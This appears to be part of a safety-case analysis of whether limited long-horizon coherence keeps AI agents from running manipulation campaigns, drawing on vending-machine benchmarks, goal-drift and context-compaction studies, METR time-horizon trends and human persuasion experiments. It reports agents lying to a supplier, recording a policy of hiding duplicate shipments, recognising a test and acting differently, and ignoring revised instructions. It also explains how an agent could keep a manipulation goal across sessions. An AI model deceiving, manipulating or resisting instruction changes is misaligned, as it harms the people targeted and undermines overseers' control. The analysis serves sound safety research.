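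A manipulator also learns about its target in pieces, so this result seems to support a coherence limit. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wanted and hadn't lost the underlying ability. Their method for correcting these misreadings reduced the performance loss across a range of models. If they are right, the finding applies poorly to manipulation, because a manipulator has its own aim from the start and doesn't have to guess it from the other person's half-finished instructions. It does still have to work out what that person thinks.

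### The same tests in late 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the vending test. Each run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

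The table gives average balances from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on later results by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year | Multiple of the $500 starting money |
|---|---|---|
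| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 times |

These sums are not comparable with those from 2025 because Andon Labs changed the test's length, scoring and tools, so the change in the models' behaviour is more informative. In the first test, all the models used their tools less as time went on. In the new one, Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to maintain a steady rate of activity throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse. The results also vary less. GPT-6 Astra's score has a margin of ±$1,074, or 7%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs in 2025 ranged from a healthy profit to no sales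 at all. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best score. The gap should not be attributed entirely to weak coherence, since an agent can remember everything and still haggle badly.

Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came twelfth. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Its memory was also poor, and Andon Labs attributed only part of the low score to excessive caution. Inferring a coherence limit from that score would require separating these causes. A model that suspects a test may also behave differently outside it, which is a problem for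 premise 4, the claim that the tests drew out the system's full ability.

The goal-drift test has become outdated even faster. Arike and colleagues already thought it too easy for the best models of 2025 and advised against using it to compare future ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 rounds of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations.

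A weakness appeared when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading experiments. A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, showed that the size of the effect depended heavily on the setting.

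In another experiment, the researchers quietly rewrote the system prompt halfway through, replacing a profit goal with an emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent was not following its current instructions, but whoever wrote the original instructions would see an extremely persistent agent. If someone tried to stop a campaign by editing the agent's instructions, the agent might continue anyway because of its history.

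Menon and colleagues also write that risks from deception and manipulation are "currently mitigated by agents' inability to steadfastly pursue goals over long contexts". This is close to a coherence-limit argument, but their main result gives it little support, because the agents held their goals for as long as the basic test lasted. The agents were still vulnerable to misleading histories, but a manipulator can avoid this weakness by keeping such material out of its own history.

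Developers now advertise this kind of persistence. Writing for Google in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described the model that tops the vending table as having state-of-the-art long-horizon capabilities.

### Summarising old context

Some of this progress comes from the models and some from the software around them. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can sustain a long task: within one context window, through a harness that works around the window's limit, or with storage that persists between sessions. A campaign of several weeks would probably use all three.

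Agents usually get around the limit through compaction. When an agent's history exceeds a set token budget, a model writes a short summary of the older messages, and the harness replaces them with it. A cruder version deletes the oldest messages. Either way, the agent can keep working indefinitely, provided that the information it needs later survives.

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

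Shiyang Chen ran a further comparison to check that the missing rule was responsible. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when the rule was written back into the same summary. The rule survived in 88% of summaries with a 300-word budget and in 23% of those with a 15-word budget.

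The losses also accumulate. After four rounds of compaction, agents broke the rule 78% of the time. They hardly ever broke a rule that was still in their context, so the rule must have disappeared in at least about 78% of cases, which implies a nearly one-in-three chance of losing it at each round. At that rate, an instruction would have at most a 1-in-200 chance of surviving 14 daily summaries. Even a 5% chance of losing the plan at each gap is enough to ruin most six-week campaigns.

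This apparently strong evidence for a coherence limit has two weaknesses. One is that developers design compaction to keep the current task going, so summaries tend to drop standing rules that seem irrelevant to that task. In a manipulation campaign, the task is the campaign itself, so an operator's restrictions on the agent would probably disappear before the agent's aim did. Compaction had much less effect on rules that models already follow because of their training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. Violations of those rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for arbitrary company policies.

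The other weakness is that the failure is easy to repair. Shiyang Chen had the harness keep a copy of the rule and insert it, word for word, after every compaction. This "pinning" brought violations back to zero in all seven models and used about 47 tokens. Keeping the oldest message also worked, while deleting messages in order from the oldest led to violations in 38% of trials. Anyone who wants an agent to remember the purpose of a campaign can pin that purpose in the same way.

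Many agents in use may lack this protection. With the summariser from LangMem, a toolkit for building agents, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of trials and GLM-5.1 in 70%, though GLM-5.1 had kept every rule when it wrote its own summaries.

### Notes that outlast a session

External memory carries information from one session to the next. During a session, the agent writes facts and plans to a file or database. When the next session starts, the harness loads some of these notes into the context window, or the agent searches for the ones it needs. The model's weights don't change, so continuity depends on the agent writing the right notes and on those notes being read at the right time.

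Agents in 2025 were poor at using their memory tools. In its best vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long report in its notepad at the end of each day and never read any of them. When Backlund and Petersson cut GPT-4o mini's context window from 60,000 tokens to 10,000, it used its notes and databases about as often as before, although the smaller window gave it more reason to use them. Every agent in that study had the same memory tools, so we can't tell from the results how much the tools helped.

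The comparison with GLM-5.1 is cleaner because it used the same model and situation and changed only whether one line was present in what the agent read. The results were 60% and zero. That line was a short note, written by a person and always in view. An agent that has to find one useful fact among thousands would gain less.

Newer models still get details wrong. Andon Labs observes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context or the agent's reasoning shows that it invented the number.

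Notes can preserve bad intentions as well as facts. In the same runs, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide them. This is a small example of how a deceptive plan could survive after the conversation that produced it had left the context window, since the agent could follow its notes without remembering the decision to deceive.

### Handing work to sub-agents

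A main agent can also delegate a task by writing an instruction for a sub-agent, which starts with an almost empty context window, does the task and sends back a short report. The details never enter the main agent's history, which stays short and contains fewer old mistakes to copy. In a campaign, one sub-agent might research the target while another checks each draft against earlier messages.

The vending agents relied on a sub-agent for physical work such as filling the machine, and many of the breakdowns began when a main agent misread the sub-agent's error message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model, often asked the sub-agent what it had done, while other models mostly gave orders without following up. Backlund and Petersson gave every model this arrangement, so their study doesn't compare it with an agent working alone.

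In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen tested the effect of note-keeping by varying which model wrote the summary and which acted on it, using five company policies. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 93% of trials when it acted on its own summaries, but in only 13% when it acted on GLM-5.1's. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of trials with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek-V4's. Each combination had only 15 trials, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

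So an evaluator who tests a model with one summariser might badly misjudge how it will behave with another. A weak model could become much more coherent if a better model wrote its summaries, and someone running a campaign could make that change without retraining either model.

### Training on long tasks

The remaining repair changes the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest approach gives one score at the end of each attempt, for success or failure. Chen and colleagues observe that this score becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

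In the earlier example, an agent completes a 42-session run about 12% of the time. About 88 of every 100 attempts therefore get the same failing score, which doesn't show which session went wrong. Many of those failed attempts consist largely of good work, which the training then discourages along with the mistake. If a second model or an automatic check rates every session, the same 100 attempts yield up to 4,200 scores, most of which can reward good work.

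Researchers call this step-level or process reward, and Chen and colleagues describe it as part of a general shift in how the field trains and evaluates agents. They warn that training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent trained to score well with a step-by-step judge could then look better than it is when a similar judge evaluates it.

It is hard to tell from public scores how much step-level reward helps long-run coherence. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, but that gain reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models.

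The evidence is clearer for a different method, which targets the losses in multi-turn conversation. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used each model as its own teacher. The teacher copy received all the details of a task in one message, while the student copy received them over several turns. Training pushed the student's answers toward the teacher's. This brought small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to 92–100% of their single-message performance. Laban and Hayashi's 15 models averaged about 61%, but those were different models, so the comparison is rough.

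The method does not need a stronger model to learn from, so frontier developers can use it too. It also works on open models that anyone can download and retrain. But most of the tasks in this line of research involve conveying information in a single conversation, so the result does not show that the trained models would stay consistent across three weeks.

### Gains that reach old models

For premise 5, that nothing added after release closes the gap, it matters a great deal whether a repair requires new weights.

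| Change | Model tested | Before | After | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer wording of the goal | Four models from 2024 | Drift of 0.51 to 0.93 | Nearly eliminated | No |
| Window enlarged from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens | GPT-4o mini | Weak business results | Worse | No |
| Rule pinned after each summary | Seven models | 30% violations | 0% | No |
| Better model writes the summaries | DeepSeek-V4 | 93% violations | 13% | No |
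| Self-teaching on split-up tasks | Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | Large loss over several turns | 92–100% of single-message performance | Yes |

Most of the easy repairs work on old models. They fix specific faults, such as a forgotten rule or a vague goal, and someone who knows what went wrong can apply them in an afternoon. A developer who sees one of these faults in testing should therefore be slow to treat it as a limit on what the model can do.

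Vending-Bench 2 gives all models the same tools, so its results give an idea of what new models contribute. The Grok series went from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7, and better notes alone probably would not have taken the older model that far. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main open problems. The two also interact. A notepad is of little use to a model that never reads it, so a stronger model may suddenly benefit from tools that did nothing for its predecessor.

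### What these tests leave out about people

All of these tests give the agent a definite goal and a way to check its progress. A vending agent can check its bank balance, a trading agent can count its shares, and a coding agent can run the program. A manipulator has to judge its progress from what the target says, and the target may be hiding doubts. Many of the 2025 breakdowns began with a false belief about a delivery that one look at the inventory would have corrected. A manipulator has no equivalent way to check whether the target trusts it, so a false belief about the target could last much longer. Good scores on simulated businesses may therefore overstate an agent's ability to run a manipulation campaign.

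However, a manipulation campaign might be easier for an agent to sustain than a vending machine business, because people help keep a conversation coherent. They bring up what they said last week, correct mistakes and return to subjects they care about. Someone who writes "remember I told you about my sister's wedding?" reminds a forgetful manipulator of what was said earlier.

The original vending runs also differ from a real campaign in their timing, because they compressed months of trading into five to ten hours of continuous computing. Nobody updated the model halfway through, and the agent never had to wait several real days for a reply. The runs test whether an agent can keep going through millions of tokens, which is more text than most campaigns would need, but they are less informative about whether a plan survives an interruption.

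Simulated suppliers are also replaceable. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and didn't get it. It then falsely told a competitor that it was already paying the lower prices, and the competitor matched them. The deception worked, but it took only one email, and if it had failed, the agent could have tried another wholesaler. A system trying to win over one particular employee can't switch targets, and it has to keep its story consistent with that person for weeks.

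Real customers have so far been harder for agents to deal with than simulated ones. When Andon Labs had agents run actual vending machines, none made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. An agent that puts pleasing people ahead of its goal would be a poor manipulator, since the target could talk it out of that goal.

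More than a year later, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let agents start real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest loss, $89 per business, although it sold nothing. The result is a reason not to read too much into profits from simulations. But 77 hours is too short to test coherence over weeks, and the rules banned agents from initiating contact with strangers.

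Pinning and note-taking also work best on things that fit in a sentence. Shiyang Chen limits the claims for pinning to rules the harness can quote. "Ask for the password after the holiday" is easy to pin, but a sense that someone is growing tired of a subject, or agreed last time only to be polite, is much harder to write down and may be out of date by the next conversation. A coherence-limit argument about manipulation depends on whether an agent can keep an accurate picture of one person's changing beliefs from week to week, which none of these experiments measured.

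## Trends in task length and how long the margin lasts

Premise 3 is that the system's coherence falls short of what a campaign demands. Nobody has published a time horizon for manipulation, so a developer who wants to know when this premise will fail has to use a trend measured on other kinds of tasks. METR's trend is the best documented, and it is based mainly on software tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

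To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own checks of the task.

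Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times. METR's staff choose a harness, adjust it on a small separate set of tasks, and look for runs in which the agent scored well by cheating. They then fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve falls from near 100% for short tasks toward zero for long ones, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

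A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works on it. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person, but they can also take much longer than they should. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. It would be better to estimate a campaign's required horizon by timing a skilled person than by using logs of an AI attempting it, since the logs would include the time spent on mistakes.

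The 50% figure also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for agents. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If campaigns vary in the same way, a system could reliably run some kinds long before its horizon reaches their length, and still fail at others long after.

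METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up.

A campaign of 15-minute daily chats over six weeks could count as one 10.5-hour task or as 42 tasks of 15 minutes each. One test is whether the campaign would go just as well if a different fraudster took over every morning with only the previous day's notes. If it would, the campaign is a series of short tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already do software tasks of that length 80% of the time in early 2025. Otherwise, it is one long task. The calculations below treat it as one long task, which favours the developer.

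### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

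METR revised its estimates in January 2026, using the same method on a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and models were getting close to that limit. The revised data gave a doubling time of about four months.

Even people who follow these figures closely underestimated how fast they would rise. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this looked much too conservative, because METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was completing so many of the tasks that METR could hardly tell how much further its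 ability went. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Harder tasks followed in November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time estimated at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 7 months |
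| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4.4 months |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 4 months |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

The rows don't fit together perfectly. Going from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is close to METR's trend. But going from 12 hours to 27 in the nine months after February 2026 implies a doubling time of 7.7 months, slower than the original trend. That looks like a slowdown until one remembers the confidence interval. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the same nine months give a doubling time of 3.8 months. The tasks had changed as well. METR fits its trends to many models at once, which is much safer than drawing a line between two of them. (Cotra's original guess of 24 hours now looks rather good, though the new tasks make it hard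 to be sure.)

The latest estimate has its own weakness. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. Measured times would be hard to get, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 160 hours would take 16,000 hours of skilled work.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons have grown faster since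 they passed 30 minutes, which makes the recent acceleration difficult to dismiss as a quirk of the scale. Beyond 30 minutes, equal multiples seem to be about equally hard, which gives some support to extrapolating from 27 hours to 160, though few tasks of that length exist to check this on.

### Turning the trend into a shelf life

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time left before it reaches a campaign's required horizon is

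L = D × log2(H*/H0)

Here D is the doubling time, H* is the required horizon and H0 is the present one. The logarithm is the number of doublings between H0 and H*. A negative answer means the present horizon already exceeds the campaign's length.

The table starts from 27 hours on 20 November 2026. It uses the current doubling time and, for comparison, the original seven months.

| Required horizon | What it might be | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
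|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 hours | 15 minutes a day for six weeks | Passed about 5 months ago | Passed about 10 months ago |
| 84 hours | 2 hours a day for six weeks | About 6 months away (May 2027) | About 11 months away (November 2027) |
| 160 hours | Four weeks of full-time work | About 9 months away (August 2027) | About 18 months away (May 2028) |

These dates are illustrative because they are based on a software metric. They would be forecasts about manipulation only if models were as good at manipulating people as they are at programming.

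Still, a more demanding campaign adds little time to the margin. At the current pace, a campaign that takes twice as much work adds 3.6 months. For the margin to last two years, the campaign would have to require about 2,740 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

The dates also mark when a system would succeed half the time, which is far too late for an inability claim. Under the constant-hazard model, a system exceeds the example pass mark of 0.1% once its horizon reaches about a tenth of the campaign's length. This makes every date in the 3.6-month column 12 months earlier and every date in the 7-month column 23 months earlier. By that standard, even the claim about the 160-hour campaign stopped holding in late summer 2026 at the faster pace, and a few months before that at the slower one.

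L covers only premise 3, so the whole argument will hold for less time if another premise fails first. L also describes the best public models as a group, so for a system already on the market it matters mainly when the developer wants to apply the claim to a successor. A developer with a stronger, unreleased model should start from that model's own horizon, which would leave less time than the table suggests.

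### How wrong the date could be

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. On 29 November 2026, in the most direct test of these numbers, ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose human times METR had to estimate because nobody had succeeded.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which shifts the date for the 160-hour campaign by less than a month.

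The horizons themselves were much less stable and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, so the 84-hour campaign, nominally six months away, might be less than two months away or more than ten. At a doubling time of seven months, the same error moves the date by more than eight months.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, and the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to test this. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need. The newest models' horizons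 would then be too low compared with those of older models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

Two other corrections would move the dates in opposite directions. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the dates forward by one to two months. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), estimated that noise in the task lengths inflates the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting it might lower them by around 30%, which would push the dates back by about two months. He was working with the older tasks, and could not rule out a reduction as small as 0% or as large as 60%. The two corrections are similar in size, so they might roughly cancel out, but nobody has applied both to the November data.

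All of this is small next to the uncertainty about how much work a campaign requires. The longest campaign in the table takes about 15 times as much work as the shortest, and at the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete takes 14 months to grow that much. Timing a few skilled people as they run a simulated campaign would narrow that range far more than settling every statistical dispute about METR's data.

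### Time horizons outside software

METR found that horizons in other kinds of work follow similar exponential trends but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In another note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that horizons in maths are similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use (working a computer by looking at the screen) are 40 to 100 times shorter.

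A developer might want to apply that discount to manipulation. If it were as hard for models as visual computer use, the system would be another 5.3 to 6.6 doublings short of the required horizon. At the current pace, this would add 19 to 24 months, putting the 84-hour campaign more than two years away.

There is little reason to think the discount applies to manipulation by text message. Models are bad at visual computer use partly because they misread screens and click in the wrong place, and those errors don't arise in text messaging. Even a hundredfold discount would only postpone the date when the margin runs out, because task length is growing at similar rates in both domains.

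More recent evidence on computer use does bear on manipulation, though for a different reason. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long, realistic computer tasks and grouped the results by how long a person was expected to take. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished anything longer. Since both models failed at most tasks even in the shortest group, their 50% horizons were presumably well below 45 minutes. METR had put the slightly older Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software, at least 16 times as long. Better models have since replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but such a large gap is unlikely to have closed completely.

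How the agents failed is more relevant than their scores. They made partial progress on most tasks but couldn't finish them. Letting them compute for longer raised their partial credit but produced few extra completions. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that all the agents handled hidden state (facts about the situation that aren't explicit on the screen) poorly. They struggled to infer unstated information, reconcile conflicting sources, and update what they knew as the task went on.

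A target's real opinion of the manipulator is this kind of hidden state. If the weakness carries over from files and forms to people, the manipulation horizon could be well below the software horizon for reasons unrelated to reading screens. That would justify a discount better than an analogy with clicking buttons. But the carryover needs to be tested separately, because language models are trained on far more text about people's feelings than about the state of a spreadsheet.

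Most other kinds of work also lack such a test. Chen and colleagues found that only a few benchmarks report how long a person would take, so nobody can calculate a time horizon from the rest. They also stress that the doubling is a measured trend, not a law.

### Judgement and slow feedback

The models that reached 27 hours did so on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America attributes their weaker results on judgement tasks, such as designing evaluations, to training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and maths, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

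Models are improving at judgement work too. A year ago, METR rated the best attempts at designing an evaluation "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar". But two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks. If manipulation is judgement work, we have no reliable value for either D or H0 in the shelf-life formula.

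Whether it belongs there depends on how quickly a manipulator finds out what works. Some feedback comes quickly, since people usually answer messages within minutes or hours, and a computer can record whether they replied, how long they stayed and whether they agreed to a small request. One system can also talk to thousands of people at once, so a developer or a criminal could collect many outcomes even if each campaign took weeks.

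These signals can mislead, however, because a target can stay interested enough to reply without getting any closer to doing what the manipulator wants. Training on replies alone might produce a system that keeps people talking but never makes its request.

How well the software trend applies therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm. A romance fraud ends in a bank transfer, which is as easy to check as a passing software test, and smaller payments along the way can act as intermediate scores. For harms like that, the software trend may be a fair guide to the rate of improvement, if not to the level of ability. Gradually weakening a research team's commitment to its safety rules is much closer to choosing a research direction, because it may take months, many other things affect the outcome, and it would be hard even afterwards to say which conversation had helped.

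A system can improve in this way without being trained on fraud, because a company that trains an agent to sell, negotiate or retain customers would give it much the same feedback for legitimate reasons.

METR found that agents also score substantially lower when a person judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. In one comparison, reported in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that passed the tests. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 data succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. The difference may be larger still inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts horizons extrapolated from METR's trend at 33 times those for real work at OpenAI.

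Manipulation is as messy as any human activity, but it may not lag as far behind. Maintainers are experts looking for faults, while the target of a manipulation campaign is usually not an expert and may not be looking for anything. A message only has to be good enough for that person on the day they read it. Employees trained to spot manipulation would be stricter judges, so the discount a developer can claim probably depends on who the targets are.

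### Will the pace change?

Most arguments for faster growth rest on AI doing more of the work of AI research. METR had unusually deep access to one developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that trajectory, a coherence-limit argument would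 stop holding long before superintelligence arrived.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public time horizons show a smaller change. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 1.2 times as fast as ryan_greenblatt's estimate of 135 days for 2025, and about 1.7 times as fast as the figure for 2024. The 3.6 months in the formula therefore already includes some of the acceleration, and a developer who halved it would count that part twice. If horizons grew at twice the 2025 pace, they would double every 2.2 months. The 84-hour campaign would then be less than four months away and the 160-hour campaign less than six.

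*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds a much faster rate by comparing models with people, who also fail at long tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task at which the model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison makes some sense for manipulation, because human fraudsters fail with most of their targets, and a system doesn't need a 50% success rate to match them. But 1.9 months can't simply replace 3.6 in the formula, because the 27 hours used there is a 50% horizon.

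The fast growth may, however, be confined to work that computers can check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have accelerated. Part of the recent pace may also come from developers devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't rise forever, and growth could slow as it levels off.

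The data so far can't settle the dispute. METR found that an exponential curve fitted results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date), and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to the revised data from 2026 and found that they matched past results about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

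Shortening doubling times matter more the further ahead the developer is looking. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The 160-hour campaign would then be 8.5 months away instead of 9.2, and no safety case should depend on a difference that small. But a developer who claimed the hundredfold discount for visual computer use would be counting on about 30 months before models could run the 84-hour campaign, and the same acceleration would reduce that to 21.

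## Studies with people over days and weeks

Time horizons measure an AI system working by itself, but a manipulation campaign also has a target, who remembers the relationship and may keep it coherent when the AI forgets. Premise 2 is that the campaign's coherence has to come from the AI system. If the target, a human operator or a file of notes can supply that coherence, a system with a short horizon could still contribute to a long campaign. Only experiments with people can test this, and most of those involve a single short conversation.

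### What one conversation can do

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough single-session test, made up of nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards slanted toward one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of the instruction also called for specific manipulative techniques, while the other prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

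Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The results varied by subject. In finance, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, and more people staked their bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In public policy, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures, but not significantly more donations. In health, the manipulative version persuaded more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but neither version had a significant effect on what people did. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

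The researchers also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the public policy conversations. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. A developer therefore can't infer how dangerous a model is by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts.

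Each person in the study had only one session, so it doesn't test campaigns. The model never had to remember someone, recover from a bad impression or wait for the right moment. The study's measure of success also includes people whom the AI persuaded honestly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study is more relevant to premise 1, that the harm needs a campaign, because it shows that people will take some small actions after a single conversation.

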